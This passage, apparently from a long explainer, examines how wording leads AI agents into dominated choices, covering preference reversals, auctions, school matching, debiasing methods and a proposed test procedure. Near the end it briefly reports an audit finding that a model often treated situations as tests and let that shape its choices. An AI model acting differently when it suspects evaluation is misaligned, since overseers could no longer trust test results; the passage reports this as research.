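The paper's other comparison, which gives it its name, is between stated probabilities and a history of past payoffs. These two versions also carry different information, because the histories had 20 or 100 payoffs drawn at random, and a rare outcome may appear too often in a short history or not at all.

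There is still reason to expect reasoning models to do better, because a model that always takes the higher average makes the same choice however the gambles are described, provided it works out the averages correctly. But this rule doesn't settle the choice when the averages are equal, as in the outbreak and storm problems, so the wording could then determine it. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, partly because of Ge and colleagues' result. A change of wording can still change reasoning models' answers. In the experiment on advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Ge and colleagues class as a reasoning model, gave a different answer in 32.6% of comparisons, and GPT-5 did so in 33.4%.

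### Choosing and pricing

Researchers can also test for stable preferences by keeping the gambles the same and changing the question. In a *preference reversal*, someone chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one she turned down. Usually one gamble offers a good chance of a modest prize and the other offers a small chance of a large one, such as an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported preference reversals in people in 1971.

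An experiment in May 2026 tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for preference reversals. It used 28 pairs of this kind and eight pairs in which one gamble dominated the other. For each pair, the models had three tasks, each in a separate session: choosing a gamble, setting a selling price for the safer one, and setting a selling price for the riskier one. Each model did each task ten times under every combination of three prompt formats and two reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

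Suppose a model chooses the safer gamble with probability c and prices it higher with probability v. A choice and a pair of prices drawn at random then disagree with probability c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v. The table gives this probability averaged over the 28 ordinary pairs of gambles in the main prompt format.

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
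| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| All disagreements | 48.4% | 30.7% |

At least part of the 48.4% total disagreement is systematic, because one of the two kinds of disagreement in the first two rows was about four times as common as the other. A model that answered every question at random would also disagree with itself about half the time, but the two kinds would be equally common. The difference between the rows is the average of c − v, which is 29 points at the lowest setting and 20 at the highest. More reasoning reduced the random disagreement by a larger proportion than the systematic part.

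When one gamble dominated the other, the models rarely put a higher price on the one they didn't choose. Their rankings became unstable when they had to trade a better chance of winning against a bigger prize.

Choosing and pricing are different tasks, so this reversal is not strictly a framing gap, but it could still lead to a sure loss. Suppose a model prefers the safer gamble but prices it at $7 and the riskier one at $9. A trader could sell the model the riskier gamble for $8.90, take it back in exchange for the safer one, and then buy the safer one for $7.10, leaving the model with neither gamble and $1.80 less. This works only if the model would buy at about the price it asks as a seller, which the experiment did not test.

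### From a framing gap to dominated pairs

An ordinary framing gap can also produce a dominated result. The proof is a version of Rabin and Weizsäcker's in which the wording changes instead of the amounts.

Suppose a model chooses between options A and B, and takes A more often under wording 1 than under wording 2. A tester offers it the choice once under each wording, and each time adds a small bonus b to the option that the wording makes less attractive:

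- Under wording 1, the model chooses between A and B + b.
- Under wording 2, it chooses between A + b and B.

If the model takes A and then B, it has one of each and no bonus. The opposite choices would have given it B + b and then A + b, which is one of each plus a bonus of 2b. The model's pair of choices is therefore dominated, although neither choice was a mistake by itself.

Let p be the probability that the model takes A under wording 1, q the probability that it takes A under wording 2, and r the probability that it takes A both times. Then:

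- The model takes A and then B, the dominated pair, with probability p − r.
- It takes B and then A, the dominating pair, with probability q − r.
- The difference is (p − r) − (q − r) = p − q.

The probability of a dominated pair therefore exceeds that of a dominating pair by exactly the framing gap. This holds even if the model's first choice influences its second, because r cancels out when one probability is subtracted from the other. When the choices come from separate sessions and are independent, r is pq, and the dominated pair has probability p(1 − q).

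GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 100% of the time under the gain wording and 38% of the time under the loss wording. Suppose it would do the same with $600 at risk. Option A keeps $200 for certain, option B gives a 1 in 3 chance of keeping all $600, and the bonus is $1.

| Choice under gain wording | Choice under loss wording | Total | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1/3 chance of $800, 2/3 chance of $200 | 62% |
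| B + $1 | A + $1 | 1/3 chance of $802, 2/3 chance of $202 | 0% |
| A | A + $1 | $401 for certain | 38% |
| B + $1 | B | 1/9 chance of $1,201, 4/9 chance of $601, 4/9 chance of $1 | 0% |

The model would take the dominated pair 62% of the time and never the pair that dominates it. For GPT-4o mini, with 83% and 23%, the figures would be about 64% and 4%. The difference between them is its framing gap of 60 points. This difference matters more than the number of dominated pairs, because a model that tossed a coin for each choice would take the dominated pair 25% of the time but the better pair just as often, and its framing gap would be zero.

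The gap also gives the average loss. The model collects a bonus with probability 1 − p under wording 1 and q under wording 2, so it collects 1 − (p − q) bonuses on average from the two decisions. A model with no framing gap would average one. Because these options have equal averages before the bonus, GPT-4.1 would earn an average of 62 cents less per pair of decisions than a model with no gap.

The argument holds only if the two descriptions are equivalent and the payoffs from the two decisions can be added together. Both decisions must therefore concern the same kind of outcome, such as dollars, because people saved in an outbreak cannot be added to hectares saved from a fire. The model must also pick an option each time. In the experiment on advice, where the model could answer "uncertain", direct reversals were too rare to produce many dominated pairs.

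If the draws are independent, as in Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions, the dominance is only stochastic. A tester can make it statewise by using one draw to decide both gambles. The opposite choices then pay exactly $2 more whatever happens.

The most doubtful assumption is that the bonus leaves the model's choices unchanged. When A and B have the same average, adding even $1 to one makes it better on average. A model that had used the wording only to break a tie might choose by the bonus instead, and would then take the dominating pair every time. GPT-4.1's 100% under the gain wording suggests that the wording does more than break ties, but none of these experiments added a bonus, so they don't show how much money a model would give up before it stopped following the wording.

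## What makes AI agents less likely to choose dominated options?

Whoever deploys an AI agent can change what it sees and how it has to answer. In auctions and school matching, such changes reduced dominated choices more than telling models to think harder. Models made fewer dominated choices when the task or the prompt showed why the better choice was safe, and more when the prompt told them to plan ahead or guess what others would do.

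### Auctions and school places

In a *second-price auction*, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The table shows the result for someone who values the item at $40.

| Highest rival bid | She bids $35 | She bids $40 | She bids $45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | Gains $10 | Gains $10 | Gains $10 |
| $38 | Nothing | Gains $2 | Gains $2 |
| $43 | Nothing | Nothing | Loses $3 |
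| $50 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Bidding $40 is at least as good as the alternatives in every row, and each alternative is worse in one. The same argument works against any other bid, so if the rivals' bids are treated as the states of the world, bidding one's true value statewise dominates every other bid. Economists call bidding one's true value a *dominant strategy* here. It stops being one if rivals can see a bid before making their own. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022) gives the example of rivals who bid $9 if the first bidder bids exactly $10, and otherwise bid nothing. A first bidder who values the item at $10 should then bid $11.

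*Deferred acceptance* is a way of assigning students to schools. Every student ranks the schools and applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally accepts the applicants with the highest priority and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice and can displace anyone there with lower priority. The process ends when no school rejects anyone. Because no place is final until then, applying to a popular school first does not hurt a student's chances at her second choice, and ranking the schools truthfully is a dominant strategy. Under the older Boston mechanism, her second choice could fill up while her first was considering her, so she could sometimes do better by ranking a safer school first.

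People often fail to play these dominant strategies. In *Obviousness around the clock*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch cite evidence that applicants misreport their preferences in the American medical residency match, which uses deferred acceptance. They also cite laboratory studies in which people bid too much in second-price auctions.

In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, the economist Li (2017) asked when a dominant strategy is easy to recognise. He calls a strategy *obviously dominant* if, at any point where a player could first depart from it, the best possible outcome of departing is no better than the worst possible outcome of sticking to it. This is absolute dominance applied to each decision. A truthful sealed bid does not meet this condition, because a truthful bid of $40 may win nothing, while a bid of $45 may win the item for $5. The bidder has to compare the two bids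 case by case, as in the table, to see that $40 is better.

An *ascending clock auction* removes the need for this comparison. The price rises until only one bidder remains, and she pays the price at which her last rival left. A bidder who values the item at $40 gets nothing if she leaves at $25, and she can do no worse by staying until $40. Once the price passes $40, she can't gain by staying. Truthful play, which means leaving when the price reaches her value, is therefore obviously dominant, and this makes the auction *obviously strategy-proof*.

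People bid better in clock auctions, but perhaps not for this reason. In *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026), displaying a clock without changing the sealed-bid auction removed about half of the difference in bidding errors between the two formats. Letting people bid as the price rose removed only another 12%, which was not statistically significant.

### How AI models played

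In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four older models in auctions with three bidders and in matching problems with four students and four schools. Each bidder's value was a random whole-dollar amount from $0 to $49. The first two columns of figures below show the average bid minus the bidder's value. The last two show how many pairs of schools the models put in the wrong order, first with the standard instructions and then with a text that described what happens after each acceptance or rejection.

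| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock | Ranking errors, standard | Ranking errors, outcomes laid out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 | 7.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | −$5.3 | −$0.3 | 2.6% | 1.4% |

The clock brought all four models closer to truthful bidding, and Gemma improved most. The clock did not show when rivals left, so the models learned nothing from rivals' exits.

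Unlike people, the models mostly bid too little. Their most common plan was to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense in a *first-price auction*, where the winner pays her own bid, but not here. GPT-4o planned to bid below its value about as often whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid (66%, 68% and 60% of plans), so it seems to have used the same strategy in all three auctions.

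Zhu and colleagues also tried a matching format in which the model only had to say whether a given school was its favourite among those left. Claude answered wrongly in 8.2% of decisions and Gemma in 1.4%, while the other two models made no errors. These rates are per decision, so we can't compare them with the ranking errors to tell whether the format helped. Also, an obviously strategy-proof version of deferred acceptance exists only for some patterns of school priorities.

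Changing the text helped even when the format stayed the same. In auctions, describing what happens after winning or losing cut the average underbid from $2.67 to $1.13. In matching, the equivalent text cut the average error from 4.2% to 1.7%. Briefly explaining why truthful play is safe also helped. In matching, models were told that "rejections only redirect, never eliminate", and the average error fell to 0.2%. In auctions, they were told that their bid determined whether they won, not what they paid, and the average underbid fell to $1.53. Both auction results were significant as planned comparisons, but not after correcting for all twenty auction prompts tested.

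Several prompts that asked for more thinking made play worse:

- When the prompt asked where a student would apply after one rejection, matching errors rose from 4.2% to 7.8%. Gemma's rose from 2.6% to 12.7%.
- When it asked what the other participants would do, matching errors rose to 5.1% and the average underbid to $3.04.
- When it asked what the others expected the model to do, the figures were 9.1% and $3.47.

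Zhu and colleagues suspect that planning prompts give models reasons to second-guess a truthful ranking. The one exception among the prompts about other people told bidders that everyone was rational and asked whether there was a strategy that all rational bidders would choose. This prompt, which points towards an answer instead of asking for a forecast, reduced the average distance between bid and value from $3.16 to $2.13.

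Telling a model to be risk-averse increased that distance from $3.20 to $4.71. Risk aversion is no reason to bid below one's value in this auction, so telling an agent that its user is cautious could make it serve her worse.

### Better bids without better explanations

Each model wrote a short plan before bidding, and Zhu and colleagues searched these plans for signs that the model understood the auction. The safety explanation reduced the average distance between bid and value from $3.20 to $1.95, but none of the 600 plans that followed repeated its main point. Laying out the payoffs reduced the distance to $1.29, but the share of plans that mentioned the second-price rule stayed at 33%.

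When a prompt told models to consider the worst case for each bid, worst-case reasoning appeared in 43% of their plans instead of 2%, but their bids did not improve significantly.

The keyword search could have missed understanding that a model expressed in other words, but a second model that read a sample of the plans also found few explanations of why truthful bidding was safe. When a plan named an amount, the model nearly always bid that amount or close to it. A developer can therefore learn from a plan what the agent is about to do, but has to check the bids to find out whether a new prompt has helped.

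### Newer models can still fail

The researchers chose the four main models partly because those models made enough mistakes to study. They also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models' sealed bids were only 3 cents from their values on average, so there was almost no error for the clearer explanations to correct.

However, one equivalent description of the second-price rule caused large errors. Bidders read that the highest bid by any other player would be their "price to win", and that they would pay this price if they bid more. Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding its exact value to missing it by $8.70 on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

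Claude Sonnet 5 bid correctly under one description and chose dominated bids under an equivalent one, which is a framing-induced dominance violation in the strict sense. In 145 plans, mostly written after the new description, it derived the formula for a first-price auction, which is to bid two-thirds of one's value when there are three bidders.

The mistake of bidding two-thirds of her value costs a bidder about 26% of her expected profit if her two rivals bid truthfully and their values are spread evenly. Under those assumptions, a bidder with value v who bids b has an expected profit proportional to vb²/2 − b³/3. This is v³/6 for a truthful bid and 10v³/81 for a bid of two-thirds of v.

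### Two methods for reducing framing effects

Two methods from 2026 are meant to make a model's answers more consistent across different descriptions of the same choice. Neither was tested on dominated options, and a model that answers consistently can still be wrong every time.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote moral dilemmas, medical emergencies, court cases and conflicts between social roles. The new versions emphasised particular values, short-term or long-term consequences, or vivid details. Their method, VALIGN, changes the model's internal activity:

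1. Ask the model which values guide its decisions, and record a pattern from its internal activity.
2. Compare its activity on original and rewritten scenarios to find the four main ways in which time and vividness change it.
3. Before each decision, tell the model to set aside urgency and emotional pull, add the value pattern to its activity, and remove the four patterns linked to framing.

The table shows how often the rewriting changed a model's decision. The middle column comes from a separate test that used an instruction to rely on values and did not change the model's internal activity.

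| Model | Original model | Instruction alone | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral (7B) | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

For Qwen2.5, the instruction alone produced nearly all of the improvement. Users of most commercial models can give instructions but can't change internal activity, because they lack access to the model's inner workings. The exact instruction also matters, since telling models to evaluate the options objectively raised the rates to between 51% and 53%, about what choosing randomly between two options would produce.

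The rates also reflect more than framing. Ordinary paraphrases changed 11% to 23% of decisions on average across all the scenarios, depending on the model and the kind of rewriting they were compared with. Some rewritten options changed the facts. In one published example, money for a community's "immediate needs" became money for its "enduring needs", which is a different policy.

VALIGN sometimes made models more consistent but less accurate. On the role conflicts, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose, but Llama's fell by 5 to 14 percentage points, and Mistral's fell by 19 points when the scenarios emphasised particular values.

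*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) proposes a method that needs no access to the model's internal activity. The model answers a question, rewrites the question with the opposite emphasis, writes a guideline for answering both versions consistently, and then revises its first answer. This takes four calls to the model instead of one.

Lim and colleagues tested eight models on questions about social stereotypes. For example, a man and a woman stay behind after a party, and the model is asked either who acted calmly or who acted irrationally. The story doesn't include this information, so the right answer to both questions is that we cannot tell. DeFrame reduced the difference in bias between the two kinds of question by 92% on average, and overall bias by 93%.

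These large reductions may come in good part from the guideline, which tells the model to answer "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, because that was always the right answer in this test. When Llama 3.1 (8B) answered open-ended questions based on stereotypes, the difference in harmful answers between the two framings fell by only 46%. On yes-or-no decisions about loans, transplants and similar matters, DeFrame increased the effect of framing on how three of the eight models treated women. An agent that has to buy one of two products can't answer "unknown" either, though it could still rewrite the question before deciding.

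### Writing every option in one standard form

A program could rewrite every option in the same form before the model sees it. For purchases, this could be the total price and a fixed list of features. For two lotteries, the program would rank each lottery's outcomes from best to worst and cut both lists at the same percentages. One lottery stochastically dominates the other exactly when it is at least as good in every row and better in one. Tversky and Kahneman's shorter marble problem, in which 58% of people chose the dominated option C, would look like this:

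| Part of the probability | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Best 6% | Win $45 | Win $45 |
| Next 1% | Win $30 | Win $45 |
| Next 90% | $0 | $0 |
| Next 1% | Lose $15 | Lose $10 |
| Last 2% | Lose $15 | Lose $15 |

These are the same pairs of outcomes as in the longer version, where everyone chose correctly. Merging all branches with the same outcome would also give a standard form, but most people choose G− when they see the gambles that way. So the standard form has to be the same for every description and also make the options easy to compare.

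If the model receives only the standard form, two equivalent descriptions produce the same prompt, so the framing gap disappears. The program should also present the options in both orders and combine the answers, because many models tend to choose the option in a particular position.

The hard part of using a standard form is filling it in correctly. In the CAVEAT shopping tests, agents sometimes found the best product and then rejected it because they had confused the list price with the full price. An agent that made this mistake would enter the wrong price in the form. The form can also leave out important facts. For example, an annual total doesn't show when the payments are due.

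### Combining decisions before choosing

In the London experiment, people stopped choosing the dominated pair when they saw all four combinations with the outcomes added up. A program could add up the combinations for an agent, but it would need to know all the decisions in advance and whether their risks are linked. It would also have to be possible to add the outcomes together.

A record of earlier choices is not enough to keep an agent from choosing a dominated combination. Suppose an agent has already taken the sure $240 in Tversky and Kahneman's problem. It can now choose a certain total loss of $510, or a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Neither option dominates the other. The combination that dominates the second option includes the gamble the agent turned down, so it is no longer available.

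The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of decisions. Ten decisions with two options each have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. When there are too many decisions to consider together, or they arrive one at a time, an organisation can instead give all its agents the same rule, such as maximising the average payout, if it can bear the risk.

### Removing dominated options first

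A program could also compare every pair of options and delete the dominated ones before the model chooses. The 2,112 products in the largest CAVEAT shop make only about 2.2 million pairs, which a computer can check quickly. Position and sales claims could then no longer lead the model to choose a dominated product, and dominated options could no longer distort its choice between the others, as they did in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio test.

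Asking the model to eliminate dominated options itself is less reliable. When Zhu and colleagues told bidders to identify and eliminate dominated bids, about a fifth of the plans began to mention dominance, but the bids did not improve significantly.

The program needs a complete list of what the buyer cares about. If the list omits noise, the program may delete a quiet washing machine because a louder one is cheaper. If the list includes every small difference, the program may delete almost nothing, because it keeps a product that is worse in nine respects but better in one. It also can't compare products that the agent never found, and it doesn't prevent dominated combinations of decisions.

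### When the outcomes cannot be listed

All three remedies work best for prices, insurance plans and simple gambles. An agent choosing whom to hire, or how to respond to a security breach, cannot list every possible outcome or its probability. If a model estimates the outcomes and probabilities, the way the options are described may influence its estimates before any program compares them. For example, a flattering application could lead the model to overrate the worse candidate, and the program could then remove the better one.

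A more cautious program would use ranges and delete an option only if its highest plausible value on every criterion was below another option's lowest. This would delete fewer good options by mistake but leave more bad ones for the model to choose.

In a clock auction, the bidder doesn't have to predict her rivals' bids, because the rules guarantee that staying in until the price reaches her value is safe whatever they do. The owner of an agent could imitate this in a sealed-bid second-price auction by using a program that prompts the agent with one price after another and bids the price at which the agent would stop. Hiring and security have no comparable rule that makes one course of action safe in every case, so breaking those decisions into small questions would not give the same protection.

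## What does a dominated choice show about an AI agent?

If an agent buys the more expensive of two identical kettles, its owner loses money. But one bad purchase doesn't establish that the agent's decision making is fragile, in the sense that it will go wrong in other tasks whenever the wording hides the better option. The agent may have made a random error, misread the options, pursued a goal the tester had not thought of, drawn a sensible inference from the wording, or recognised the experiment and acted out the expected result. Some of these explanations excuse the agent, while others, such as misreading, point to a different fault.

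### Random slips and misreadings

A tester can show an agent the same choice twice and use the true-and-error model to estimate how many dominated choices are random slips. This matters to the agent's owner because asking again helps only against slips. Suppose an agent picks the dominated option in 10% of runs, at random. If the software asks three times and follows the majority, the failure rate falls to 2.8%. But if a misleading description makes the agent pick the dominated option in 60% of runs, the same majority vote raises the rate to 64.8%. Frequent slips are a reason not to trust an agent with an important purchase, but they are not evidence that wording misleads it.

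An agent that reads $45 as $40 may compare the options well and still choose the worse one. Its reasoning is then not at fault, though the agent still may be. If it misreads prices equally often under every description, framing isn't the cause. But if it misreads them only when the delivery charge appears on a later page, the framing affects its choice by causing the misreading.

Some wrong answers are hard to explain as misreading. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) ran classic psychology experiments on AI models, including Solomon Asch's test of conformity. Participants in that test say which of three lines matches a reference line, after several other people have all given the same wrong answer. When the prompt named the experiment, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B followed the group in 83% of runs. In those runs, it stated the correct answer and then overrode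 it. The model's written explanation may not reveal why it followed the group, but it had not simply misjudged the lines, since it had already written the correct answer.

### Goals the tester did not foresee

Whether an option is dominated depends on what the chooser cares about, and some people care about regret. Herweg and colleagues gave 237 people two chances each to choose a stochastically dominated lottery, and 52% did so at least once. People who had accepted the rule against choosing dominated options broke it about as often as people who had not (52% and 54%).

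The participants then saw the rule next to their choices and could change either. Herweg and colleagues called a violation deliberate if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it, and a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changed their choices to fit. Of the violations of dominance that matched one of these patterns, 45% were deliberate, compared with 70% across all four rules in the experiment. Among people who had accepted dominance at the start, only 13% of these violations were deliberate. These percentages leave out people whose behaviour was harder to interpret, such as those who accepted the rule but kept breaking it.

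Another 112 people chose between the same lotteries with the payoffs listed from lowest to highest, and nobody chose a dominated one. The list made the dominance easy to see, but it also left out which payoff in one lottery went with which payoff in the other, and this removed the reason for regret. Either change could explain the result. A tester who rewrites a choice for an AI model can have the same problem, because a clearer description may also remove a reason for choosing the dominated option.

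Asking a model whether it would correct its choice is less informative than asking a person. Models tend to go along with what the questioner seems to expect, so a model might also change a good answer.

Choosing deliberately doesn't by itself excuse an agent, because the agent is supposed to serve someone else's goals. If the owner wants the cheapest kettle, an agent that pays more to avoid regret has served her badly, however carefully it reasoned. Distrust of an unusually low price is easier to defend, because the owner might share it.

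### Information in the wording

Two logically equivalent descriptions can still give the listener different information, because speakers do not choose their words at random. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) therefore proposed a stricter standard, under which two descriptions are *information equivalent* only if neither conveys anything relevant to the choice that the other does not.

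In one experiment, people describing a research team's record to a manager were more likely to give the number of successful projects if the team was impressive than if it was weak. So a manager who hears that 30 of a team's 50 projects succeeded, rather than that 20 failed, has some reason to think well of the team. It is not irrational to give the team a larger budget after hearing the first description than after hearing the second.

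Such inferences can produce a framing effect by themselves. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment about a basketball player who either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". People who read "made" tended to infer a lower success rate for a typical player than people who read "missed" did. Another group, who saw neither frame, received these guesses along with the player's full record of shots made and missed. They valued the player more highly when the guess came from someone who had read "made". Among people who knew a lot about basketball, the ordinary framing effect was much smaller, presumably because they already knew how well a typical player shoots.

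A language model could learn the same habits of speech from its training text, and using them would often help it understand its user. This is a weaker defence of GPT-4o, which often chose headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" over a cheaper pair that one in ten buyers returns. Every seller would prefer the more flattering sentence, so a buyer learns little about the headphones from seeing it on a shop's page.

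Leaked information also does not clearly explain why people choose differently between a sure option and a gamble when the wording changes from gains to losses. Both options get the same kind of wording, and McKenzie and colleagues know of no evidence that it favours one of them. They defend these choices by arguing that preferences can be incomplete. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20 without an exact figure in mind. She then has no settled preference between the hat and $15, and she still has none if the offer rises to $16. If she takes the hat under one description and the money under another, neither choice is worse than its alternative.

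Many people see nothing wrong with being influenced by how options are worded. In another experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, a doctor could tell a patient either that a treatment cures 80% of people or that 20% remain sick. Just over half of the participants thought the patient would be wise to let the version she heard influence her. Reading arguments for and against this view made no significant difference.

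Neither defence excuses a dominated choice when the options are fully described. McKenzie and colleagues note that the dominance principle, unlike invariance, does not assume that preferences are complete or that wording carries no information. In the choice between G+ and G−, the numbers show which gamble is better. Shop listings give the buyer less information, and if their wording is real evidence about a product's quality, an option that looks dominated to the tester may not be dominated given what the buyer knows.

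McKenzie and colleagues concede that individually harmless choices can also add up to a dominated pair. They doubt that this happens often outside the laboratory, partly because people may repeat an arbitrary choice when they face similar ones later. An AI model that starts each session without a record of earlier ones cannot avoid dominated pairs across sessions in this way.

### Acting out a known experiment

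A model may also have learned how people answer in a famous experiment and give the same answer. To test this, Bose gave gpt-oss-120B a choice between a sure option and a gamble, with the outcomes worded as gains or as losses. One version used the well-known disease outbreak problem, and the other used an invented problem. Bose described the choice as a framing experiment in some prompts and as a routine task in others.

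The table shows the share of runs in which the model took the sure option with the gain wording, minus the share with the loss wording. A value of 0.5 is a framing gap of 50 percentage points, about the usual figure for people. In the last column, the prompt also described the model as skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others.

| Problem | Experiment not named | Experiment named | Named, with the "skeptical" description |
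|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreak | 0.020 | 0.619 | −0.319 |
| Invented problem | 0.019 | 0.787 | −0.456 |

Naming the experiment created nearly the whole effect. The effect was larger on the invented problem than on the disease outbreak, which suggests that the model had not only memorised the result for the outbreak. It may have learned the general pattern that people show in framing experiments. Bose used only one model and one scenario of each kind, and did not test whether the wrong name would have produced the wrong effect.

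When the experiment was not named, the framing effects may have been near zero partly because the model took the sure option almost every time under both wordings, leaving little room for a gap. But with the "skeptical" description, and still without the name, the model took the sure option only about half the time. There was then plenty of room for a gap, yet it was only 4 points for the outbreak problem. For the invented problem, it was 14 points in the opposite direction from the usual one.

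Other models, including the six that Chandramouli and Gernand tested, show large framing gaps without such a label, so the label can't explain every gap. Those models may still have recognised the outbreak problem.

Naming an experiment in the prompt brings out the human mistake in only some models and tests. In the conformity test, gpt-oss-120B followed the group only when the prompt named the experiment, but two Llama models almost never followed it even then. In a test of sunk costs, naming the experiment had no effect on gpt-oss-120B. It was told that continuing a project had poor prospects and that stopping was more cost-effective, and money already spent made almost no difference to its choice.

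An AI model could get a dominance test right or wrong by imitation. Birnbaum's gambles have been in print for decades, along with the answers most people give and the explanation of why those answers are wrong. A model might choose G− because most people do, or G+ because its training data included the explanation, and neither choice would show how it handles a new pair of gambles.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested when nobody has said so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model found that in 43% of transcripts, Mythos had internally treated the situation as a test and had let this shape a choice. The share was 32–36% for three earlier Claude models. Anthropic gave little indication of how Mythos's choices changed, so an agent could do better or worse in a test than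 at work.

### What passing shows

Respecting dominance is a weak requirement, and an agent can meet it while making terrible decisions. Suppose an agent always maximises the average payout, which guarantees that it never picks a dominated lottery. Its owner has $10,000, and someone offers a bet with a 51% chance of doubling all her money and a 49% chance of losing it. The agent accepts because the bet would leave her with $10,200 on average, and it accepts again each time the bet is offered. After ten bets the average is about $12,190, but the owner has only about a 1 in 840 chance of having any money left.

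Avoiding dominated choices in plain cases is also little evidence that an agent will avoid them when the wording changes. GPT-4o almost always chose the cheaper of two identical products, and Claude Sonnet 5 bid its exact value under the standard description of a second-price auction, but different wording led both to make worse choices.

Complete indifference to wording isn't ideal either, because wording sometimes carries useful information. McKenzie and colleagues compare framing effects to visual illusions in which people misjudge a flat drawing because they see it as a scene with depth. One man who lost his sight at age three and regained it about 40 years later did not experience one such illusion because he had trouble seeing depth in images at all, which also made his everyday vision worse. Similarly, an agent that ignored every hint in its user's phrasing might have no framing gap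 but be a poor assistant.

A model that gives the right answer in a questionnaire may not act on it. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models scored high overall on established tests of rationality, and that larger models did better. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that can predict an opponent's next move, or say that two players should take turns, and then fail to act on it. A model might likewise explain dominance correctly and still put the worse product in the cart.

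### Does the measure predict anything?

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the consistency of people's choices in an experiment was associated with 15–19% more household wealth.

In the experiment, 1,182 people from a representative panel of Dutch households each made 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts, with different prices each time. Only one account would pay out, and each had an equal chance of being picked. Choices are inconsistent if, for example, someone picks A when she could have had B, and later picks B when she could have had A with money to spare. The consistency score measures how much all her budgets would have to shrink to remove these inconsistencies. The average score was 0.881, meaning that budgets would have to shrink by about 12%.

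The main analysis of wealth covered 517 households and used the score of the person who managed the household's finances. It compared households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structures. Adding measures of past income, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness barely changed the result. The study cannot establish that consistency makes people richer, because some other ability could produce both consistency and wealth.

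Someone can choose consistently and still pick dominated options. Suppose a person's budget buys 100 points in account X, 50 in account Y, or a mixture at those prices, and only one account, picked at random with equal chances, pays out. If she puts 20 points in X and 40 in Y, she has an even chance of getting 20 or 40. Putting 40 in X and 30 in Y would have given her an even chance of 40 or 30, so her choice is stochastically dominated. Someone who always puts everything in Y is perfectly consistent, but picks a dominated option whenever Y is the more expensive account.

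In the study's 2013 working paper, Choi and colleagues also calculated a stricter score that counted violations of dominance. This score had no detectable link to wealth after they controlled for the consistency score, so testing for dominance as well did not improve the prediction. People who respect dominance may still be wealthier than others, because the two scores were strongly correlated. Better evidence that dominated choices matter in life comes from cases where people lose money directly by making them, such as the employees who overspent on health insurance.

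A limited search found no study that tested whether an AI agent's dominated choices or framing gaps in an experiment predict its failures in real tasks. The nearest evidence concerns other tests. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) reports that models with excellent scores on standard benchmarks often did poorly at office work such as reading data files and querying databases. Newer and larger models were not always better at it. Even within one mock shop, a measure of one weakness can poorly predict another. Judging by its bias towards certain positions on the page, Claude Sonnet 4 should usually have missed a slightly cheaper listing, but it almost never did.

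A convincing study would need to separate the ability to avoid dominated options from general ability. More capable models tend to do better at both lottery questions and office work, so performance on the two would probably be correlated even if avoiding dominated options had no special importance. Choi and colleagues could compare hundreds of households with similar incomes and education, but there are far fewer AI models to compare. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and models from the same company are too alike to count as fully independent cases. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by training several versions of one model that differ mainly in how often wording leads them to choose a dominated option, and giving them all the same real work.

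## How can an AI agent be tested for dominated choices caused by framing?

A tester can give an agent the same choice in two forms, one that makes the better option obvious and one that hides it. If the agent picks the worse option more often in the second form, and nothing else differs, the description is the cause. The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the owner's goal so fully that nobody could defend the worse option.
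2. Write each pair of options in a transparent and an opaque form.
3. Use a program to check that both forms describe the same options and that one option dominates the other.
4. Vary the order and the labels of the options.
5. Use new stories and numbers, and avoid the vocabulary of psychology experiments.
6. Ask each question in a new session, at several reasoning settings.
7. Once the agent has chosen, ask it which option is better.

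### A choice between two suppliers

Suppose a company asks its agent to choose between two suppliers' contracts. The profit depends on how the deliveries go:

| Contract 1 | Contract 2 |
|---|---|
| 88% chance of $140,000 | 82% chance of $140,000 |
| 6% chance of $24,000 | 6% chance of $132,000 |
| 6% chance of $20,000 | 12% chance of $20,000 |

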